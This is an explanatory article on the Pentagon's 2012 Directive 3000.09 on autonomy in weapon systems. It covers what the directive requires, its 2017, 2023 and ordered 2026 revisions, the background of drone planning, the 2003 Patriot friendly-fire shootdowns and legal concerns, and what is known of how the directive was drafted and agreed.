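# The 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapon systems: why it was written, what it said and how it was read

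## What is Directive 3000.09?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the United States military's policy on weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version on 21 November 2012. It was the first national policy on such weapons that any government had published. The directive set a general standard for the human judgment that a weapon's design must allow, sorted weapons by their autonomy and intended use, and required approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials for some of them. The department made minor amendments in 2017 and replaced the directive in January 2023 with a longer version based on the same standard. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update.

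### An internal order

A directive is an internal Department of Defense order signed by the secretary or deputy secretary. It sets policy and assigns responsibilities, while lower-ranking documents called instructions and manuals fill in the procedure. Most directives are mundane. *DoW Issuances*, the department's public index of directives, has 3000.09 in the same list as directives on student meals and the running of the *Stars and Stripes* newspaper. "DoW" stands for "Department of War", a secondary name that the Department of Defense has used since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Recent official documents use this name.

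The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applies to every part of the department, including the secretary's own office, the military departments that run the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as special operations) and the defense agencies. It does not bind anyone outside the department, such as the CIA or allied armies, and it matters to arms manufacturers only because their military customer has to follow it. The directive contains no penalties, and compliance depends on the chain of command and on officials doing the jobs it assigns to them.

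The directive is therefore neither a statute nor a treaty. Congress did not vote on it and no other state agreed to it, so the department can rewrite or cancel it alone, and a president can order the department to do so. In the summer of 2026, a Senate panel approved a defense bill with rules on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out that the bill's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is already in Directive 3000.09. Enacting the requirement as law would still make a difference, because the Pentagon could then no longer drop it by itself.

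Some of the directive's obligations have an independent legal basis. Paragraph 4.b requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when its forces may fire. The law of war and the treaties would bind American forces even without the directive.

### What the 2012 text contains

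The 2012 directive is fifteen pages long. The first four pages contain the policy and Carter's signature, and the rest are four enclosures and a glossary.

The directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in crewed and uncrewed weapons. It also aims to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that damage people or objects the human operators did not intend to target. Because of this second aim, much of the document deals with software testing, tamper protection and operator training. It does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence".

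The directive covers a weapon's design, purchase, testing and use in the field. It applies to non-lethal force and "non-kinetic" force, such as electronic jamming, as well as to missiles and guns. It also covers guided munitions that can tell targets apart and select them independently. The policy is not specific to drones. It can apply to a defensive gun aboard a crewed warship, but not to an unarmed surveillance drone.

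Paragraph 2.b lists the exclusions:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations
- unarmed, unmanned platforms
- unguided munitions, such as a bomb that simply falls
- munitions that an operator guides manually, with a laser or a wire for example
- mines
- unexploded explosive ordnance

The directive gives no reasons for these exclusions. Some are easy to guess, since an unguided bomb does not select targets and a person steers a wire-guided missile all the way. Mines are a less obvious exclusion, because an armed mine goes off without any further human decision and so, on a loose reading, resembles the weapons that the directive regulates. The later revision kept the cyber exclusion, according to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

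The directive's general standard is that all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons within its scope must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To support this standard, the engineering requirements say that a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended, and otherwise break off or seek further human input. It must also resist failures that could give unauthorized parties control. Its interface must make sense to a trained operator, give traceable feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

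The directive divides weapons into three types. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself. A human-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operators can stop it. Semi-autonomous weapons, together with certain defensive and non-lethal uses of autonomous ones, go through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process. Any other use needs approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Foreign sales follow the existing rules on technology transfer.

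Enclosure 1 lists eight older documents that the directive relies on. Enclosure 2 covers testing. One of its rules requires a weapon that has passed its initial operational tests to be tested again after any software change, to make sure that its critical safety features still work. Enclosure 3 sets out what the three senior officials must check. Enclosure 4, the longest, assigns tasks to each office, from the under secretary for policy, who oversees the whole subject, to the assistant for public affairs, who approves guidance on how the department talks about it. Commanders in the field may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the pre-cleared uses unless they first obtain the senior approval. The glossary, at the end of the document, defines the terms these rules depend on.

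### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate about these weapons uses different terms. The "loop" is the cycle in which a weapon and its operators detect something, decide whether to attack it, and fire. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only after a person decides that it should. With a human "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it attacks and nobody can intervene.

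The 2012 directive does not use the word "loop". Writers often apply these terms to its categories anyway, treating semi-autonomous weapons as "in the loop", human-supervised ones as "on the loop" and the remaining autonomous ones as "out of the loop". This works as a rough guide but can mislead in two ways. The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones, so it is broader than "out of the loop". Also, "in the loop" suggests that a person approves each shot, whereas the directive's semi-autonomous category depends on whether a person selected the target, and the weapon may time the shot itself. A homing missile can count as semi-autonomous even if it locks on to its target only after launch, provided that the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the target they chose.

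### The legal review of weapons

Before the US military acquires or fields a new weapon, its lawyers must review whether it is lawful. Many states conduct such reviews because Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to. The United States has not ratified that treaty and conducts its reviews under Pentagon rules instead. The lawyers consider whether any specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it would cause suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether forces can direct it at a military target. They assess the weapon as it is meant to be used and do not approve particular attacks, so a commander can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully.

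The requirement for legal review is older than the 2012 directive, which cites Directive 5000.01 of 2003 on the acquisition system, Directive 2311.01E of 2006 on the law of war program and, for non-lethal weapons, Directive 3000.3 of 1996. Carter's text mostly added rules on timing and coordination. A weapon that needs senior approval must have a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding, both in coordination with the Department of Defense's general counsel. The deputy secretary can waive the other requirements for senior approval in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Weapons that don't need senior approval must still be reviewed, because the department also made the armed services responsible for legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in general.

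### Versions since 2012

The department had to reissue Carter's directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. Otherwise it would expire on 21 November 2022, ten years after he signed it. On 8 May 2017, about six months before the five-year mark, the Pentagon published Change 1. A note in the amended edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) describes the changes as administrative, which is fair as far as the policy goes. For example, a 2014 instruction on cybersecurity replaces a 2002 directive on information assurance, and the rules on weapons stay the same. But Change 1 also removed the expiry clause, and the note does not list that removal. This mattered a little, because the 2012 text was still in force nine weeks after it might otherwise have lapsed. It is unclear how strictly the Pentagon would have enforced the date, since its index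 of directives still includes several from the early 1980s.

Kathleen Hicks, who by then held Carter's old post, approved the replacement, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) "reissues and cancels" the 2012 directive. It runs to 24 pages, adds the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence and sets up a working group on autonomous weapons. The department's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed the revision partly to changes in the world and in the department, and partly to a rule that directives must be renewed within set periods. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision to reporters, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

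The 2023 version of the directive kept the general standard that weapons be designed to allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but changed "shall" to "will". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that "shall" indicates a legal obligation and "will" only a prediction. An unnamed Pentagon official told a briefing for civil society groups that the department had just followed its style guide. The official's explanation is more plausible, because the 2012 text already mixes "shall", "will" and "must" in its requirements, with no sign that they were meant as three grades of duty. In an internal order, the department can also use either verb to state what it expects of its own staff.

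The latest instruction to revise the directive is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broad order to speed up the use of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Section 3(a) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update of Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for an update that supports the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems, respects the chain of command and fits the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It does not prescribe the new wording.

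That left room for worry about the direction of the change. Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Outside analysts focused on the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in late July for updating them but otherwise leaving them alone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed the bigger step of treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

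No new version of the directive had been publicly reported by early December 2026. In mid-August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War index still dated the directive 25 January 2023 and listed no changes. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plans for a new drone command without mentioning a revised directive, though it had no particular need to mention one. The Pentagon could have finished the update without announcing it, and it does restrict access to some directives. But the index normally lists even restricted directives by title and date, and a new policy on autonomous weapons would be hard to keep out of the news for three months while senators were asking about it. Most likely, the department missed the deadline and the 2023 reissue remains in force.

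## Why did the Pentagon want a policy on autonomous weapons by 2012?

The 2012 directive has no preamble explaining why the Defense Department wrote it, so the best evidence is in older planning documents. Between 2009 and 2011, Air Force and Pentagon planners predicted that armed drones would become more autonomous, and wrote that the department needed to settle its policy before that happened. Worries about friendly fire, jamming and the law of war explain much of what the directive contains, but the evidence that any of them led the department to write it is weaker.

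### Plans for more autonomous drones

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had turned drones and ground robots into ordinary military equipment. The president's budget for 2011 requested about $6.6 billion for unmanned systems, out of $36 billion planned over five years, according to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*. But these systems needed many people, and much of the early appeal of autonomy was that it would save labor. The Air Force wanted to keep 65 drone patrols going around the clock and calculated that this would take 1,750 pilots. In November 2010 General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that analysts stared at "Death TV" for hours looking for a single target.

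The *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* looked furthest ahead, covering unmanned aircraft systems from 2009 to 2047. The service's secretary and chief of staff approved it on 23 June 2009, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). Air Force planners expected that by 2047 computers would complete the cycle of observing, deciding and acting in millionths or billionths of a second. That is too fast for people to take part in a decision, so the planners expected them to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". They also expected artificial intelligence to let drones make combat decisions, within legal and policy limits, without always needing human input.

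This forecast reached the press within weeks. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) correctly reported that humans would monitor the drones and could override them, but its headline made a conditional forecast sound certain. The planners had written that letting a machine make lethal decisions was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". They wanted leaders to decide whether machines should have this ability, when to use it, who would be responsible for mistakes, and how far to limit their autonomy. The planners were also uneasy about nuclear strike, where they thought the technology might be ready before the safeguards.

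The Air Force asked for these decisions "in the near term", so that policy would guide the technology instead of following it. It could not issue a policy for the whole department, but it was clearly asking for something like the document that Ashton Carter signed three and a half years later.

The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* for 2009–2034 set out a plan for aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels across the whole department. The 2011 edition came closer to asking for a directive. It argued that no amount of testing could guarantee that a complex system was free of errors, so the department needed guidelines for what should happen when a system failed or met a situation nobody had foreseen. Such guidelines, it said, "will especially be necessary for autonomous systems that involve the application of force".

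The 2011 roadmap also described how armed drones were controlled at the time. A human decided whether to use force and which target to attack, and the planners expected this to continue "for the foreseeable future". They noted that the United States had for decades operated defensive weapons with human-supervised autonomous modes on crewed ships and at installations.

The directive treats the same weapons in similar terms. It allows human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend "manned installations" and "manned platforms" without senior approval, and like the roadmap it emphasizes who chooses "individual targets". This resemblance is the strongest link between the earlier plans and the 2012 text, and it is probably not a coincidence. The directive's drafters may have borrowed from the roadmap, or people already working on the policy may have supplied the roadmap's paragraph. But the roadmap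 was not binding. It recorded what planners expected and did not make any official responsible for approving exceptions.

### Uncertainty about what was allowed

Before 2012, a Pentagon program manager who wanted to build a weapon that selected its own targets had to follow the law of war and the ordinary purchasing rules, but had no policy specific to autonomy. Paul Scharre, then a civilian policy analyst at the Pentagon, later led the group that drafted the directive. He recalled in a Carnegie Council podcast that around 2009 officials recognized what he called an "accidental robotics revolution" in Iraq and Afghanistan. They drew up roadmaps for more autonomy, but "it was very fuzzy what that meant". Some of the robots carried weapons, and people were already asking how much autonomy they were comfortable with.

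Scharre was speaking about fifteen years after the event, about a policy he had helped to write. He described a general unease but did not name a weapon that had stalled for lack of a rule. Documents from the time do support him on the fuzziness. They defined autonomy differently, so an engineer and a lawyer could easily have used the word for different machines. In the 2011 roadmap, an "automatic" system follows a path that people have set for it, while an "autonomous" one chooses its own behavior to reach a goal that people have set. The planners then divided autonomy into four levels, from "human operated" to "fully autonomous". A year later, a panel of outside experts rejected that approach in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The panel included automatic actions in its definition of autonomy and urged the department to stop arguing about levels.

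The board also reported that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers making independent decisions and "taking uncontrolled action", and that in some cases this was limiting the use of autonomous technology. The Air Force's planners, by contrast, were looking forward to drones that could do most of the work of crewed aircraft. Without a rule, a cautious commander could treat a weapon as off limits while an ambitious program office assumed it could proceed.

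It is harder to establish what military lawyers believed. The Air Force's planners listed the legal questions as unresolved, which suggests that the planners had not received a clear answer, but doesn't show that lawyers were blocking any project.

The directive dealt with this uncertainty mainly by specifying whom to ask. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*, Scharre said that it "lays out this process" for considering and reviewing such weapons but does not supply an overarching policy on autonomy. That would make sense if the drafters wanted to end confusion without deciding in advance which weapons the department would accept.

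### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

One of the Pentagon's highly automated weapons had already killed the wrong people. Patriot is a US Army air and missile defense system whose software helps classify objects that a ground radar detects and direct interceptor missiles against them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to Ali al-Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It carried an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, which sends coded signals that identify the aircraft as friendly to air defenses. According to a press account of the Royal Air Force inquiry in the AI Incident Database, this system had stopped working, and the crew did not know because a power failure had also disabled the cockpit warning light. Believing it was safe to begin their approach,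 they descended rapidly from 23,000 feet, about 16 miles from a Patriot battery on the border. The battery's crew had about a minute to respond. The Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the battery fired. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, died.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, as SpaceNews reported. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody died. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was the third man killed in these incidents, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported.

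The British eventually blamed the Tornado's loss on the aircraft's faulty IFF, while an unofficial account held that the Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The two explanations are compatible, since a working IFF signal might have corrected the Patriot's mistake, and better classification would have made the missing signal less dangerous.

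The Pentagon asked its Defense Science Board to investigate. The Defense Science Board (2005) found a chain of failures but often had too little data to establish exact causes. The military's IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the investigators were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defense units also shared much less information than commanders tended to assume, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

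The most important finding for autonomy was that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people might be too slow. But Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in a campaign with some 41,000 allied flights, more than 4,000 for every missile, so even a very small error rate could kill allied crews. All nine missile engagements succeeded or probably did, and the board called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Yet the Army Research Laboratory put the friendly fire rate at 18% of engagements, which corresponds to two aircraft out of eleven targets.

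Training had made the problem worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". The system had human supervisors, but they were not well prepared to overrule it.

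The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The directive's requirements for understandable interfaces, clear feedback and trained operators would all have been useful to a Patriot crew in 2003. In 2012, the board's later study cited research on Patriot when it warned that systems with more autonomy had brought new kinds of failure, including deadly friendly fire.

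The 2003 Patriot shootdowns more likely influenced the directive's rules on engineering and training than the decision to have a policy. Carter signed the directive nine years after the shootdowns, and it mentions no accident. If it had been mainly a reaction to them, it would probably have been strictest about automated air defenses. Instead, it left supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks to the ordinary approval process.

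### Jamming, hacking and lost links

A remotely flown drone depends on a radio or satellite link that an enemy can attack. US Air Force planners admitted in 2009 that there was never "a 100 percent guarantee" that a signal would arrive. They listed jamming, interception and intrusion among the threats to satellites, and warned that the weak GPS signal was easy to jam. They wanted to keep crewed aircraft for strategic targets in case the links proved unreliable and leaders lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

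The risk of losing contact was also an argument for autonomy. The 2011 roadmap pointed out that an autonomous system could keep working underwater, in caves or under enemy jamming, where its operators could not reach it. But if an autonomous weapon chooses a wrong target after the link fails, nobody can call it back. The 2012 directive addresses this worry most clearly in its rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. When communications fail or degrade, such a weapon must not select and attack targets that an authorized operator has not already chosen.

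In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's control link and then "spoofed" its GPS, feeding it false signals so that it would land in the wrong place. American officials blamed a malfunction. The incident showed what could go wrong, whichever account is right, but its link to the directive is speculative. The RQ-170 was unarmed, so the directive would not have applied to it, and the Air Force had been writing about jammed links since 2009.

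The directive's glossary counts both accidents and enemy action as "failures". The definition includes even a "perceived" loss of function and lists causes from human error to unexpected situations on the battlefield. Most of these causes had an obvious precedent or had appeared in an earlier warning.

| Cause listed in the directive | Earlier event or warning |
|---|---|
| Human error and human-machine interaction failures | Patriot operators in 2003 had learned to trust a largely automatic system (Defense Science Board) |
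| Malfunctions | The Tornado's IFF failed without a warning light (AI Incident Database) |
| Communications degradation | No data link can be fully guaranteed (US Air Force) |
| Software coding errors | The growing complexity of software would strain existing methods of checking it (Department of Defense) |
| Cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain | Software needs protection during development as well as in use (Defense Science Board) |
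| Jamming | An enemy can block the GPS signal that drones rely on (US Air Force) |
| Spoofing | Iran's account of how it captured the RQ-170 in 2011 |
| Decoys and other enemy countermeasures | The services should have teams work out how an enemy would respond to American systems (Defense Science Board) |
| Unanticipated situations | Algorithms "may fail, and fail badly" outside the conditions they were programmed for (Department of Defense) |

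The match shows that the drafters' fears were common in the Pentagon, but not where the drafters got each item, since any experienced weapons engineer might have produced a similar list.

### Legal questions

The law of war includes rules that are difficult to turn into software. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack combatants and military objects but not civilians. A computer may recognize the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar, but it is much harder to program it to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or to detect that a soldier is trying to surrender. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no fixed formula for weighing the two, and the value of destroying a particular bridge can change within an hour.

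The 2011 roadmap restated that personnel must comply with the law of war when they use autonomous weapons, but it did not discuss these rules one by one. Elsewhere it said that artificial systems lack the human ability to step back from a problem and reconsider an unfamiliar situation in light of what the commander wants. An attack that was lawful when the operator launched the weapon might therefore become unlawful before it struck, without the weapon detecting the change.

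Accountability was among the questions the Air Force's planners had wanted leaders to settle. Investigators can ask what a pilot who bombs the wrong house knew and intended, but if a weapon chose the house, the commander who sent it, the operator who switched it on and the company that wrote its software may each have had only a small part in the result. The directive makes the people involved responsible for following the law, but does not explain how to divide the blame for a failure none of them could have foreseen.

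Autonomy also posed a practical difficulty for the lawyers who review new weapons, because they need a reasonable idea of what a weapon will do when forces use it as intended. The 2011 roadmap forecast that machine learning would let some systems "develop modified strategies for themselves", and that the exact behavior of such systems in the real world would become steadily harder to predict. The Defense Science Board found a similar problem in testing, since nobody could list every situation an autonomous system might meet or every response it might give. A legal review based on those tests would have the same gaps.

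The directive addressed legal concerns through procedure, requiring a two-stage legal review that involves lawyers while the design can still change. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" also includes civilian damage beyond what the law of war allows, so it treats some legal failures as engineering failures that designers must work to prevent. The evidence that legal concerns helped cause the policy is stronger than the evidence that the Patriot accidents did, because the Air Force had named unsettled legal questions as a reason to hold back lethal autonomy. But the Pentagon was already obliged to review weapons, and if it had been worried only about the law, it could have issued a shorter instruction to its lawyers.

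### The Defense Science Board's study of autonomy

In July 2012, four months before Carter signed the directive, the Defense Science Board delivered the study that criticized "levels of autonomy". The Pentagon's acquisition office, which Carter then headed, had commissioned it on 29 March 2010. The office asked the panel to look for "more aggressive application of autonomy", for opportunities the services had missed, and for new vulnerabilities.

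The panel, led by the roboticist Robin Murphy and James Shields of Draper Laboratory, concluded that the military was using too little autonomy. It blamed poor design, weak coordination of research between the services, and the Pentagon's rush to send equipment to war. No unmanned autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before it reached the field. Troops often first learned to use these systems in combat, and some did not trust them to work as intended.

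The panel's main proposal was a new approach to design, in which engineers would decide explicitly which tasks to give the computer and which to leave to the person, and would allow that division to change during a mission. They should also consider how an improvement in one area would affect others, since software tuned for expected situations may be more likely to fail in unexpected ones. The panel recommended research into testing autonomous systems and more attention to jamming and cyber attacks.

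All this overlaps with the directive's concern for testing, interfaces and enemy interference. Carter was involved in both, so some influence is plausible. But the panel stopped collecting information in October 2011. Its list of briefings includes the services, laboratories, manufacturers and the acquisition office, but nobody from the policy office that would oversee the directive. The panel's main recommendations do not include an approval process for autonomous weapons or a standard of human judgment over the use of force.

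The two documents partly conflict on some points. The panel wanted the department to give up fixed levels of autonomy, while the directive sorts weapons into types, although these depend on who selects the target and not on how clever the machine is. The panel also warned that software which interacts unpredictably with its surroundings was a particular challenge for agencies used to regression testing (retesting after software changes), which the directive made compulsory. The study and the directive probably grew out of the same discussions inside the Pentagon, without the study shaping any particular clause.

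In November 2012, a notice by the Federation of American Scientists contrasted the directive's concern with failures with the board's call to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The quoted words come from the board's description of its assignment, though its conclusions pointed the same way. The contrast is smaller than it looks because the board had found that mistrust was holding back the use of autonomy, and rules on testing and approval could give commanders a reason to trust a new weapon.

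### The debate outside the Pentagon

Academics had been arguing about armed robots for several years by then. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned in the *Guardian* in 2007 that machines could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and called for international rules. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose research the US Army had helped to fund, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that robots might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers, because they would not act out of fear or anger. He proposed an "ethical governor" in the software to block unlawful attacks. In September 2009 Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for limits on such weapons. The Air Force had already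 asked legal and ethical questions about them, so the committee cannot have been the first to raise these at the Pentagon, although Sharkey's earlier articles may have helped to make them familiar. The directive also cannot have been a response to *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because the report came out only two days before Carter signed.

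## Who wrote the directive, and how was it agreed?

A working group led by Paul Scharre in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the secretary's civilian staff, drafted the 2012 directive. Ashton Carter signed it and later described the policy as his own. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any account of the drafting, so what outsiders know comes mostly from what these two men wrote years later. Scharre, the directive's main author, has said far more about it than Carter did.

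### Scharre's working group

Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger before he joined the secretary's staff in 2008. According to *Paul Scharre*, his contributor biography at Just Security, he stayed until 2013, and his efforts led to the department's first policies on autonomy in weapons and on directed energy weapons, such as lasers. In *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, Scharre makes the narrower claim that he led the group that drafted the directive. *Robotics revolutionary*, an interview in the Army's acquisition magazine, Army AL&T, gives him the same role. Biographical notes like these usually come from their subject, so they are weak confirmation, but no rival claim from 2012 has surfaced.

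The people who wrote the 2012 directive are sometimes confused with those who revised it later. In 2026 the ChinaTalk podcast's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* described Michael Horowitz as the man "who wrote Directive 3000.09". Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote it for the 2023 reissue, as the same page explains a few lines later.

The directive's first page is labeled "USD(P)", for the under secretary of defense for policy, whose office was responsible for it. Michèle Flournoy held that post until February 2012, and James Miller succeeded her. Scharre became special assistant to the under secretary in 2013, so he was most likely below Miller when Carter signed. It is not clear how many managers were between them, or how closely Flournoy or Miller followed the draft.

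The group's membership is not public either. The best guide to it is the permanent working group that the 2023 reissue set up to advise on individual weapons. That group has members from the policy, acquisition, research and testing offices, the general counsel's office, the department's chief digital and AI office, and four parts of the Joint Staff. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary on the reissue, Scharre (2023) noted that this was a wider set of offices than the ones that decide, and called the arrangement "fairly typical" for the Pentagon. The 2012 group probably drew on much the same offices, apart from the digital and AI office, which did not exist until 2022. But its job was to write a policy for the armed services to follow, so it may well have included them too.

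The group's dates are also unclear. Scharre has said that he was involved in the debate on lethal autonomy from 2008, and he told the Carnegie Council that the department became aware of the issue around 2009, but neither remark establishes when the group first met. The directive's references include a Pentagon instruction dated 26 September 2012, so somebody was still editing the document in the eight weeks before it was issued, if only to update the references.

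### Carter's account

Carter became deputy secretary in October 2011, after two and a half years as head of the acquisition office. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Carter (2022) wrote that, "being technologically inclined", he "established the Pentagon's official policy" in 2012. He recalled imagining himself in front of the news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, telling reporters that it was tragic but that the machine did it. He thought the public would rightly find that answer immoral.

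He also said the directive does not call for a "man in the loop" because such wording would have been "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible". The machines are meant to work faster than people and often without contact with them. His example was an anti-aircraft missile that steers itself with a seeker in its nose, using software that engineers wrote years earlier. The phrase about human judgment was meant to suggest that the department would insist on other, more practical forms of it.

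Carter got some details wrong. He called the directive a memorandum, and he wrote that the department had reissued and refined it several times, although by early 2022 it had made only administrative changes, in 2017. These mistakes don't affect his account of his motives, but that account is hard to check, and a former secretary of defense writing about ethics had some reason to make moral responsibility central to it.

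It is also hard to tell how much of the policy was Carter's. If he conceived of it as deputy secretary, as he implied, the drafting took thirteen months at most. That would fit Scharre's account if Carter asked for a policy and the group then wrote one. It is just as possible that the group was already at work and brought him a text he liked. His signature doesn't show how much he contributed, because staff prepare the documents a deputy secretary signs. His reasons for avoiding "man in the loop" are specific enough to suggest that he took an interest in the wording, though he could have picked them up from a briefing.

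### How the Pentagon agrees on a directive

Instruction 5025.01 of 26 September 2012 sets out the procedure. In outline, the responsible office writes a draft and may first share it informally with colleagues elsewhere. It then sends the draft for formal comment to the parts of the department whose duties it would affect. Each can agree, agree with comments, or object. The drafters revise the text and try to settle the objections themselves, and more senior officials deal with any that remain. The general counsel's lawyers check that the text is legally sound, and the department decides whether to make it public. The directive then goes to the secretary or the deputy for signature.

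This gives many people a chance to delay or weaken a directive. For a policy on autonomous weapons, the acquisition office would have looked for anything that delayed its programs or conflicted with its purchasing rules. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have asked whether commanders could still get the weapons they needed. The Army, Navy and Air Force already owned missiles and defensive guns with a good deal of autonomy, and would not have wanted to justify them again. The lawyers had existing rules on weapon reviews to protect.

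These are guesses based on what each office does. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the drafts, the comments or any formal objections, so people outside the Pentagon can't know who objected to what, or whether an earlier version was stricter.

### Signs of bargaining in the text

Several provisions in the finished directive look like concessions to a particular office, but each also has a more ordinary explanation.

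| Provision in the 2012 text | Who may have wanted it | Duller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both under secretaries and the chairman must approve a weapon outside the listed categories | All three, since each can block the others | Policy, purchasing and military advice were already their separate jobs |
| Homing missiles and existing ship defenses need no senior approval | The armed services | New rules often start from current practice |
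| The deputy secretary cannot waive the legal review | The general counsel | Other directives already required the review |
| The two under secretaries and the chairman may request a waiver | All three, if "and" means that they must ask together | The drafters may not have given the word much thought |
| Field commanders send their requests for such weapons through the chairman | The Joint Staff | This is a normal channel for such requests |

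The approval rule is the most convincing of these. It makes the policy office share the decision with the officials who buy weapons and with the country's most senior military officer. The policy office was responsible for the directive and might have been expected to keep the decision for itself, and a single official could have run the reviews more quickly. The armed services got no vote, although they develop most of the weapons and have to submit them for review. They may have accepted this because the directive left most of what they already had alone.

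The legal review is weaker evidence. It was the one requirement that nobody could waive, but the general counsel's lawyers may not have had to ask for that. The requirement was older than the directive, and it would have been strange for a new policy on risky weapons to create a way around it.

Enclosure 4 of the directive assigns duties under ten headings. It mostly follows existing divisions of responsibility, and an office given its usual work had little reason to object. The acquisition office has "principal oversight responsibility" for standards of testing, safety and reliability, while the director of operational test and evaluation has the same responsibility for standards of realistic operational testing. Congress had created the testing director's post in the 1980s so that someone independent of the weapons buyers would judge whether weapons worked in the field, and the directive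 keeps the two roles separate. It assigns training to the personnel office and advice on information security to the chief information officer.

The directive's wording is also slightly inconsistent. The two under secretaries are to review "weapon systems" that need senior approval, but the chairman's entry mentions only "autonomous weapon systems". Paragraph 4.d covers some semi-autonomous systems too. Different offices may have supplied their own entries without anyone comparing them closely, or it may just have been a slip.

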